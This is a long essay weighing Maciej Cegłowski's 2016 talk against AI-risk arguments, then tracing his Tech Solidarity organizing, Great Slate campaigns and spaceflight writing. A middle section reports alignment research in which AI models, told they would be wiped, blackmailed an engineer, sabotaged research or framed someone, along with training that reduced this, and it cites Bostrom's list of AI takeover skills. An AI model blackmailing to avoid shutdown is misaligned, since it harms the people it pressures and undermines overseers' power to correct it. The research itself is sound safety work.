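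Cegłowski's political objection does not depend on how likely the AI risk is. He says officials under communism used the same argument to explain why everything was broken, saying they had to fix the world before ordinary life could improve. He lives in California, which has the highest poverty rate in the United States, and sees his rich industry do nothing about it. Gray's reply to the charge of grandiosity is about probability. He grants that it would be surprising to live at a pivotal time and that people should start out doubting it. But he argues that pivotal times have happened, such as the invention of agriculture, and that enough evidence should persuade someone that they are in one.

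### A basket of beliefs

Cegłowski says that a person who accepts AI risk also has to accept "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs". These include beliefs in tiny machines that can make anything, minds copied into computers, and colonies across the galaxy. Another is that a kind AI could rebuild the dead from other people's memories, and his example is a simulation of his father that would always be disappointed in him.

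The talk also links these beliefs to the idea that we live in a simulation. According to this idea, a future historian with enough computing power could rerun the Second World War, with conscious people in it, to see what would have happened if Hitler had taken Moscow. Those people would one day build simulations of their own. Simulated worlds would then far outnumber the real one, so ours is probably simulated. Cegłowski counts four separate routes to immortality in these beliefs and asks what other belief system offers so many. He likens them to a religion in which the AI has the attributes of God, the end is near, and believers need money. He also says that believers see themselves as the hero, Batman, and that none of them wants to be the sidekick, Robin.

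The charge has persisted. In Boing Boing's post on the talk, Cory Doctorow added that the story comforts people whom technology has left behind, because they can tell themselves that progress has gone beyond everyone's understanding, not just their own. Price quotes critics in a 2023 *Washington Post* article who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

Gray answers that beliefs often come in clusters because they share an underlying principle, but a person can still judge each one separately. Someone can think that alignment is important but galactic expansion is a waste, or that tiny machines are impossible. Gray himself doubts the simulation idea. Christiano's warning about a takeover supports Gray's point, since it doesn't depend on immortality or other galaxies. Gray also points out that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can do it.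 Telling such promises apart requires looking at the arguments and the results.

Motives can also lead people to worry less about AI. The promise of eternal life gives people a reason to want a friendly superintelligence, and so perhaps to believe that one is coming, but little reason to believe that it will kill them. A company selling AI has a clear motive to think its product is safe.

Gray's larger complaint is that arguments from appearances can be used against unusual views whether those views are right or wrong. A clown who says 2+2=4 is as easy to mock as one who says 2+2=5. His best example is Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yield wheat may have saved a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this beforehand, the outside view would have led people to dismiss him, because almost nobody in history could truthfully have made the same claim. Gray says people can accept missing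 every unprecedented success like this where experiments are cheap, but not where a mistake would do great harm.

I don't think Borlaug's case shows that the dismissal would have been unreasonable. Nearly everyone who promises to save a billion lives is wrong, so someone who knew only the prediction should have doubted it, though much less after seeing the wheat growing.

A listener who can't yet judge a claim directly can fairly use the base rate, the share of similar claims that came true, as evidence, as long as the earlier claims really are similar. Prophecies of doom by a set date have a very poor record, so a stranger who brings a new one deserves very little belief at first. That record counts for less as direct evidence comes in, just as the rarity of a disease counts for less after a reliable test comes back positive. Gray says that once he has heard good arguments, he needn't care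 much whether the speaker looks like a crank. Alexander worries that a listener may not be able to tell which arguments are good. Experiments would help such a listener more than further argument.

### String theory and alchemy

Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", after the branch of physics that is notoriously hard to test. He says AI risk is fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Gray admitted in 2017 that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem".

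Researchers can now run experiments on at least part of it. Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested which kinds of training would prevent such behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22% of the time across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

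The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. To their surprise, the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples, with 85 million tokens (fragments of words), brought it to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a user has the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as the 85 million, and the model trained on them also behaved best on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

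Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. In a separate set of tests, *AM-Bench* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 gave well-behaved and fully reasoned responses in 85.4% of scenarios, compared with 99.5% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6. This is consistent with the earlier finding, though the two models differ in other ways too.

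Critics of string theory don't get results like these, in which a sensible guess fails and a stranger one works. Cegłowski still has a point about superintelligence, because nobody can experiment on a machine that doesn't exist. Kutasov and colleagues call aligning a superintelligence an unsolved problem, and they can't rule out bad behavior that their tests miss. Drawing conclusions about a superintelligence from Sonnet 4 still takes a long chain of reasoning, but it now starts from something people can measure.

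Cegłowski's cure for AI anxiety was "better scifi", especially the novels of Stanisław Lem, who had lived through war and dictatorship and knew the limits of utopias. One result from Kutasov and colleagues would suit his argument. They suspect that Claude had learned how AIs behave partly from science fiction. When they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles together with new stories about decent, level-headed AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

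Cegłowski argues that the science of mind is where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. He credits the alchemists with keeping lab notebooks, asking good questions and correctly thinking that matter consists of tiny particles. But they couldn't weigh gases precisely enough to discover that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients, and they were obsessed with mercury, which mattered less than they thought and poisoned them. He says students of the mind also have clues, such as consciousness, sleep and the way children learn, but can't tell which of them, like mercury, matter less than they seem to.

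The best passage in the talk doesn't obviously support Cegłowski's side. He imagines sending Isaac Newton a modern chemistry textbook. Newton would learn that people can turn base metals into gold, that the gold comes out radioactive, and that the same knowledge lets them destroy a city with two handfuls of metal. The alchemists were confused about nearly everything, but the power they were looking for was real and more dangerous than they imagined. Ignorance is a reason to distrust detailed forecasts, including forecasts that all will be well. Gray adds that people might build a machine that solves problems without understanding consciousness. Developers have since built very capable systems without any settled theory of mind.

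### Playing the machine

Cegłowski thinks the most harmful effect of the belief is what he calls AI cosplay, in which believers start to act the way they imagine a superintelligence would. Bostrom lists six skills an AI would need to take over the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Cegłowski thinks Silicon Valley's believers work from the same list. His favorite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. Altman had teams working on reinventing cities and, by Cegłowski's account, was doing secret political work to swing the 2016 election. Cegłowski had also heard self-described rationalists call people they thought ineffective "non-player characters", a term for the background characters in a video game.

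Cegłowski sees a wish to skip politics behind this. He says believers expect a superintelligence to take over the world, so they feel justified in trying to take it over first and fix it. Gray agrees that treating people as pawns is dangerous, but he doubts that people who work on alignment are worse about this than other programmers or engineers. He adds that nobody would set the budget for nuclear security by how much they liked the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

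Altman was a good person to watch, since he had already co-founded OpenAI and went on to run it as it became one of the leading AI developers. But he is weaker evidence about the effects of believing in superintelligence. Any ambitious company wants to do technology research and make money, and Cegłowski doesn't compare Altman with equally powerful executives who never thought about superintelligence. The belief may have made Altman ambitious, or ambitious people may find the belief attractive.

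The charge also doesn't separate people who fear AI from people who are building it. The two groups overlap. Christiano, for example, announced in September 2026 that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit to work on reducing the risks, according to Semafor. But a person who thinks AI could give someone unstoppable power has a strong reason to object when a company tries to get it. Cegłowski's argument about data has the same problem. He says believers want as much surveillance as possible because data improves AI. That describes a builder's motive, and Gray can't see why worrying about a machine's goals would make anyone want more microphones in people's homes.

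### The drains

Near the end of the talk, Cegłowski quotes John Rich, who warned that cholera would kill a lot of people if everybody "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains". Cegłowski likens the drains to the ways people use AI to exploit others or carelessly build immoral behavior into automated systems. He compares people who worry about AI risk to atomic scientists so busy asking whether they would burn the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

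Gray expects the opposite effect, because attention to one danger of AI probably draws attention to related ones. He also thinks the long-term problems are harder and need an earlier start. If they turn out to be easy, people will have lost little by starting early.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this in three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

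The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. The one hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had more participants.

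*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, where many people discuss AI risk, takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

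Her wording is better because the experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. People can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. Price accepts that these limits force choices, and argues for a research community that works on both kinds of risk together. Cegłowski was also talking about the people who run the technology industry, not the public. Finding out whether the fear distracted them would require tracking their budgets, hiring and lobbying.

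## Tech Solidarity and Cegłowski's later political work

Cegłowski ended the 2016 talk by asking people to deal with AI "as it actually exists". A month later, he tried to do so himself by organizing the people who build and run the systems. Donald Trump had won the presidential election in the meantime. Cegłowski had warned about Trump's deportation plans in June, and Trump had also promised to create a registry of Muslims. Cegłowski thought the tech industry already held the data for both plans.

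Through Tech Solidarity, Cegłowski worked on the problems he thought people were neglecting, and he kept unusually frank records of what happened. Those records can't establish whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

### A hundred people and some donuts

The first meeting, in San Francisco on November 28, 2016, drew around 100 programmers, designers and other technologists. In his notes on it, Cegłowski (2016) lists three goals for the attendees: to start meeting while things were calm, as people prepare for earthquakes before they happen; to make the data their employers held less dangerous; and to work with local groups that already understood the city's problems.

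For the data, he suggested that programmers get together with colleagues and imagine that technically skilled people had arrived with legal authority and complete access to the company's database. They would then work out what queries those people would run to find Muslims, undocumented immigrants or trans people. A query is an exact request for records, so writing one forces a team to notice which stored facts identify people. A company may never have asked its users about religion, for example, but its location data could show who visits a mosque every Friday. The team could then look for ways to anonymize that data, or use it to train a model and discard the original. Cegłowski accepted that companies wouldn't give up their business model, and only hoped to "throw sand in the gears".

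The rest of the evening consisted of four invited speakers, a series of three-minute talks and a moderated discussion. Jennifer Friedenbach of the Coalition on Homelessness said that tech people typically ask her whether an app can solve homelessness, but she wanted them to phone the mayor and demand double the homelessness budget. Another lesson was that asking how to help worked much better than arriving with solutions worked out from first principles, the habit Cegłowski had criticized in programmers that June.

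People also compared ways to protect data from the authorities. One internet provider automatically told customers when it received a subpoena for their records, unless a gag order forbade it, which had a deterrent effect. According to the notes, a prewar Dutch database helped the Nazis during the occupation, and 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium. The two countries differed in other ways, so the database may explain only part of the gap.

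### From a pledge to labor law

After the first meeting, Leigh Honeywell and Ka-Ping Yee drafted the Never Again pledge. Signers promised to quit their jobs rather than build a registry of Muslims or anything like it, and to work to reduce the data their companies kept. Nearly 3,000 people signed within days.

Tech Solidarity soon held roughly monthly meetups in several American cities, according to its own description in The Wolf Report. At the first New York meeting, on December 18, Cegłowski called for collective action "up to and including forming trade unions at Facebook and Google". His notes from the meeting (Cegłowski 2016) include a short course in labor law from Michelle Miller, co-founder of coworker.org, a site where employees campaign to change company policies. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over wages and working conditions.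 Their employer can't fire or threaten them for it, or offer them a bonus to stop. At least two people have to act, because the law treats one worker's complaint as a mere "gripe". Section 7 doesn't cover supervisors or independent contractors.

This law doesn't obviously help a programmer who objects to a database. Miller answered with the example of Wells Fargo, a bank that made its tellers push accounts on customers who didn't need them. Some tellers were so upset that they cried in their cars, and Miller, who isn't a lawyer, argued that an ethical problem that causes that much stress affects working conditions. About 3,000 tellers joined a campaign over three years, and the bank's chief executive stepped down in 2016 after a Senate hearing. The tellers also had help from the press and Senator Elizabeth Warren.

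Liz Fong-Jones, a technical manager, gave advice on persuading a company from inside. She said employees should find out why managers made a decision, avoid careless leaks, and send complaints through at most half a dozen people, because an executive who hears from a thousand will get defensive. She thought a company that tolerated dissent at all would take employees seriously if 5% of the staff dissented openly. People at the meeting estimated that stopping a proposed change could take days or weeks, but that reversing an established decision could take years and forming a union could take five to ten years.

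In early January, Cegłowski (2017) pointed out a weakness in a promise to quit. Engineers on an H-1B, a temporary work visa, lost their legal status the day they left the job, so quitting meant having to leave the country. He said the company couldn't fire them if they went on strike instead. He overstated the protection, since American employers can often hire permanent replacements for strikers, but his argument explains why he wanted to move from individual promises to collective action.

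### The one lever

Cegłowski made the full argument for employee pressure at a technology conference in Philadelphia on April 18, 2017, in a talk published on Idle Words as *Build a Better Monster* (2017). He said web companies collect data to target advertising and to train machine-learning systems. The advertising works rather badly, which makes the companies want more data, because they can always tell investors that the next kind of ad will work. The learning systems show people whatever keeps them clicking.

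The night before the talk, he had opened YouTube in a private browser window, started from a news item about demonstrators in Berkeley, and clicked on recommended links. Within five clicks he reached a conspiracy site that claimed Trump was planning a world war. "Nobody programmed the behavior into the algorithm," he said. A few clicks on one evening are weak evidence about all of YouTube, but they illustrate his point that such a system can push people to extremes without anyone intending it.

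This is close to an argument he had rejected six months earlier. A system with a simple goal had found a harmful way of pursuing it, and he thought nobody could simply give it a moral compass. He called such algorithms "irreducibly alien", an idea he credited to the writer Zeynep Tufekci. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same defect and far more ability. Cegłowski could answer that he had only doubted that a *brilliant* mind would have such a simple goal, and nobody thinks YouTube's recommendations come from one. But he plainly agreed that a machine can do a lot of harm without malice or sentience.

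Cegłowski wanted people to be able to delete any data stored about them, companies to keep behavioral data for weeks instead of years, and the government to break up Facebook. He then considered ways to force these changes on the companies. He thought consumer boycotts would fail because hardly anyone can avoid Google. Advertisers might help with limited goals, but not with abolishing the system they use. Shareholders couldn't outvote founders who had kept control. Regulation was "tricky" because the companies had capable lobbyists and lawyers. The press depended on online advertising for its survival.

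That left employees. Engineers are hard to hire, expensive to train and slow to replace, and Cegłowski thought a small operations or security team could shut down a whole company if its members acted together. He saw complacency as the main obstacle, since tech workers trusted their founders and considered labor organizing distasteful.

The argument has a gap, because Cegłowski also says that some of his reforms "can only come through regulation". Employees can't pass a law, though they might stop their employers from fighting one. Their power also depends on their scarcity, and he warned that this power wouldn't last because machine learning would soon need fewer skilled people. METR's time-horizon results suggest he was right to worry.

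### What the pressure achieved

According to Cegłowski, once employees began signing the pledge, companies that had refused to comment on a Muslim registry rushed to promise they would never build one. The timing fits his account, but the companies were under other pressure too. Their leaders had just had a widely noticed meeting with Trump, and a coalition of more than twenty organizations was campaigning for the same promise. The pledge probably helped, but the order of events doesn't show how much.

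The companies also gave up very little by making the promise. Cegłowski told the New York meeting that a list of three million American Muslims could probably be kept in a spreadsheet, so a government could build one without Google's engineers. He liked to quote the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who said that a Muslim registry already existed and was called Facebook. The pledge's commitment to destroy dangerous data would have protected people more, but none of the victories Cegłowski listed in Philadelphia involved a company deleting data.

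A coalition of campaigners persuaded the outgoing Obama administration to abolish NSEERS, a program that had required men from a list of mostly Muslim countries to register with immigration officers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Elica Vafaie of the Asian Law Caucus told the January meeting that more than 80,000 men complied, 13,000 faced deportation and no known terrorism convictions resulted. The program had been dormant since 2011, but abolishing it meant Trump couldn't simply restart it.

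Cegłowski's list of victories also included Google, where employees walked out over Trump's travel ban and the founders responded with statements of support. At Uber, he said, employees forced the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, off Trump's advisory council. But at the same time, customers were deleting their Uber accounts in protest, the kind of boycott he expected to fail. Uber is much easier to give up than Google, though.

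The best-known later test came in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The employees had ended Google's work on Maven without any of the labor action Cegłowski thought necessary, but they had no contract or law to hold the company to its wider promise.

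A union contract could do that. Tech Solidarity moved away from workplace organizing, but other groups have continued it. The Tech Workers Coalition, whose website hosts the *TWC Security Guide List*, has local chapters, a union job board and a gathering for organizers in San Francisco.

### Thirteen candidates

On September 13, 2017, Tech Solidarity gave a whole evening to a political candidate for the first time. Jess King was running for Congress around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in a district that Republicans had held since the 1940s. "Resistance is not a platform," Cegłowski told the meeting, according to notes by Tech Solidarity (2017). He was proud that the group had raised over $250,000 for civil-rights and immigration organizations and helped journalists and activists with security. But he thought that lasting change required winning elections, and that Democrats were wasting money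 on television ads, apps and consultants when they should pay people to knock on doors. The audience of 70 gave King just over $25,000.

This grew into the Great Slate, a group of Democratic-backed House candidates in Republican-leaning districts. In Idle Words' *The Great Slate* (2018), Cegłowski gave two reasons for the effort. A Democratic House could investigate any attempt to rig the 2020 census, which would determine how many seats each state got for a decade. A heavy Republican defeat would deter other politicians from copying Trump's appeals to white nationalism.

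At first he chose candidates informally, by reading campaign-finance filings and traveling to meet people. Later he looked for large, fairly poor districts that leaned Republican by 4 to 14 points, where a woman was running with much less money than her opponent. He called this the "Dollar General strategy", after the discount chain, because it meant going where the big players wouldn't. Axios (2018) listed the slate among several efforts by tech people to help Democrats, including Tech For Campaigns, which had recruited almost 10,000 volunteers. Gruber (2018) promoted the slate in *The Great Slate*, a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, and quoted its figure of $1.18 million raised in the third quarter. The slate raised nearly $5 million in total.

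Four days after the election, Cegłowski (2018) told his donors in *The Great Slate Post Mortem* that the Great Slate "got stomped", although Democrats had won the House. Eleven of the thirteen candidates had lost by a large margin and one narrowly. The last race, in Maine, was undecided. Jared Golden trailed by about 1,900 votes, but Maine lets voters rank the candidates, and officials still had to redistribute about 23,000 votes from two independents. After they did, Golden won by 3,509 votes.

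Even the Maine win didn't count as a success for the strategy by the test Cegłowski had set a week before the election. He had written that any win outside Maine would be a free seat that nobody expected, since the Maine race was already a mainstream, well-funded contest.

The Lancaster race was the best test of his belief in organizing. King's campaign called every household in the district more than once, held about 56 town halls and, Cegłowski believed, knocked on over 100,000 doors in the final week. A court had meanwhile redrawn the district, which now leaned Republican by 14 points instead of 5. King lost 59% to 41%, about what forecasters expected for such a district. Nobody knows how King would have done without the organizing, but if it had brought out many new Democratic voters, the result should have beaten the forecast.

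J.D. Scholten, who ran in Iowa against Steve King, a Republican whom Cegłowski calls a Nazi sympathizer, came closest to winning among the candidates who lost. He lost by 3 points in a district where the previous Democrat had lost by more than 22, though King was in the middle of a scandal and had lost corporate sponsors.

Cegłowski told his donors that he had been wrong about several things, including what field organizing could do and whether well-funded progressives could inspire rural voters. He found himself "understanding politics less than I ever did". The result was poor, but working on a present problem had the advantage of letting him test his theory. He spent a year and $5 million on it and found out on a fixed date that most of it was wrong, a kind of test that nobody can schedule for a disaster from superintelligence.

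### The 2020 slates

Cegłowski kept working with campaigns, and Tech Solidarity trained their staff in computer security. Its *Security Guidelines for Congressional Campaigns* (2019) promised good protection against being "Podesta-ed", a reference to the Clinton campaign chairman whose emails hackers stole in 2016. In May 2019 he testified about privacy before the Senate Banking Committee, so he hadn't given up on regulation. That August he joined the protests in Hong Kong and wrote about how people there organized. In *Protests and Power*, an essay from October 2020, he complained that Americans were hoping for change without doing the hard work of turning protest into votes.

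His own plan for 2020 was less direct than the one for 2018. Tech Solidarity's *The Great Slate 2020* (2020) asked for donations to five rural House candidates in states with close Senate races. All five had also run in 2018. The Senate campaigns already had more money than they could usefully spend, but a House candidate who brought out neglected rural voters might help the Senate candidate on the same ballot. Golden kept his seat and the other four lost. Democrats won only one of the five Senate races, in Colorado.

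A parallel effort, Tech Solidarity's *The State Slate*, funded campaigns for state legislatures, where budgets are small. It began with eleven candidates in Florida, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and North Carolina. According to its fundraising page on ActBlue, a platform for Democratic donations, it raised nearly $2 million for 41 races over three rounds, or just under $50,000 per race, and then added 14 more campaigns. The effort aimed to win majorities but gained none in the targeted states. The Nation reported that Democrats lost ground in state legislatures across the country despite record spending. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Did Tech Fail Down-Ballot Democrats?*, control changed hands only in New Hampshire, where it went to the Republicans.

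Golden was still in the House in November 2025, when a colleague wrote about his coming departure in *With Jared Golden's exit, a wake-up call for Democrats* (Blue Dog Coalition, 2025). The Great Slate's donation page is closed, though Tech Solidarity writes there that this may be temporary.

### Rockets

Cegłowski's recent essays are mostly about spaceflight. In *Why Not Mars* (2023), on Idle Words, he wrote that landing people on Mars would cost more than half a trillion dollars and had no realistic prospect of happening before 2050. *The Lunacy of Artemis* (2024) questioned NASA's program to return people to the Moon. In March 2026, Cegłowski (2026) announced a weekly newsletter called "Mars for the Rest of Us".

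These essays contain some careful reasoning about risk. *The Shape of a Mars Mission* (Idle Words, 2025) explains that a crew on the way to Mars can't turn back or get help, so small risks add up. Cegłowski imagines a 30-month mission with a 3% chance each month that a critical system breaks. The chance of getting through without a breakdown is then 0.97^30, or about 40%.

In *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly* (Idle Words, 2026), Cegłowski objected to NASA's plan to send four astronauts around the Moon. On an uncrewed flight in 2022, chunks had come out of the spacecraft's heat shield, and three of four large bolts in it had melted through. NASA decided that a different path through the atmosphere would make the next flight safe. Cegłowski replied that this decision relied on the same models that had failed to predict the damage. He argued that NASA should fly again without a crew first, even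 though he thought the astronauts would probably land safely.

People who worry about AI often similarly want developers to show that a powerful system is safe before other people's lives depend on it, even if disaster is unlikely. In 2016 Cegłowski had instead expected the worriers to prove their case. He had better evidence against NASA than they had about AI, though, because the heat shield had already flown and its damage was visible in photographs.
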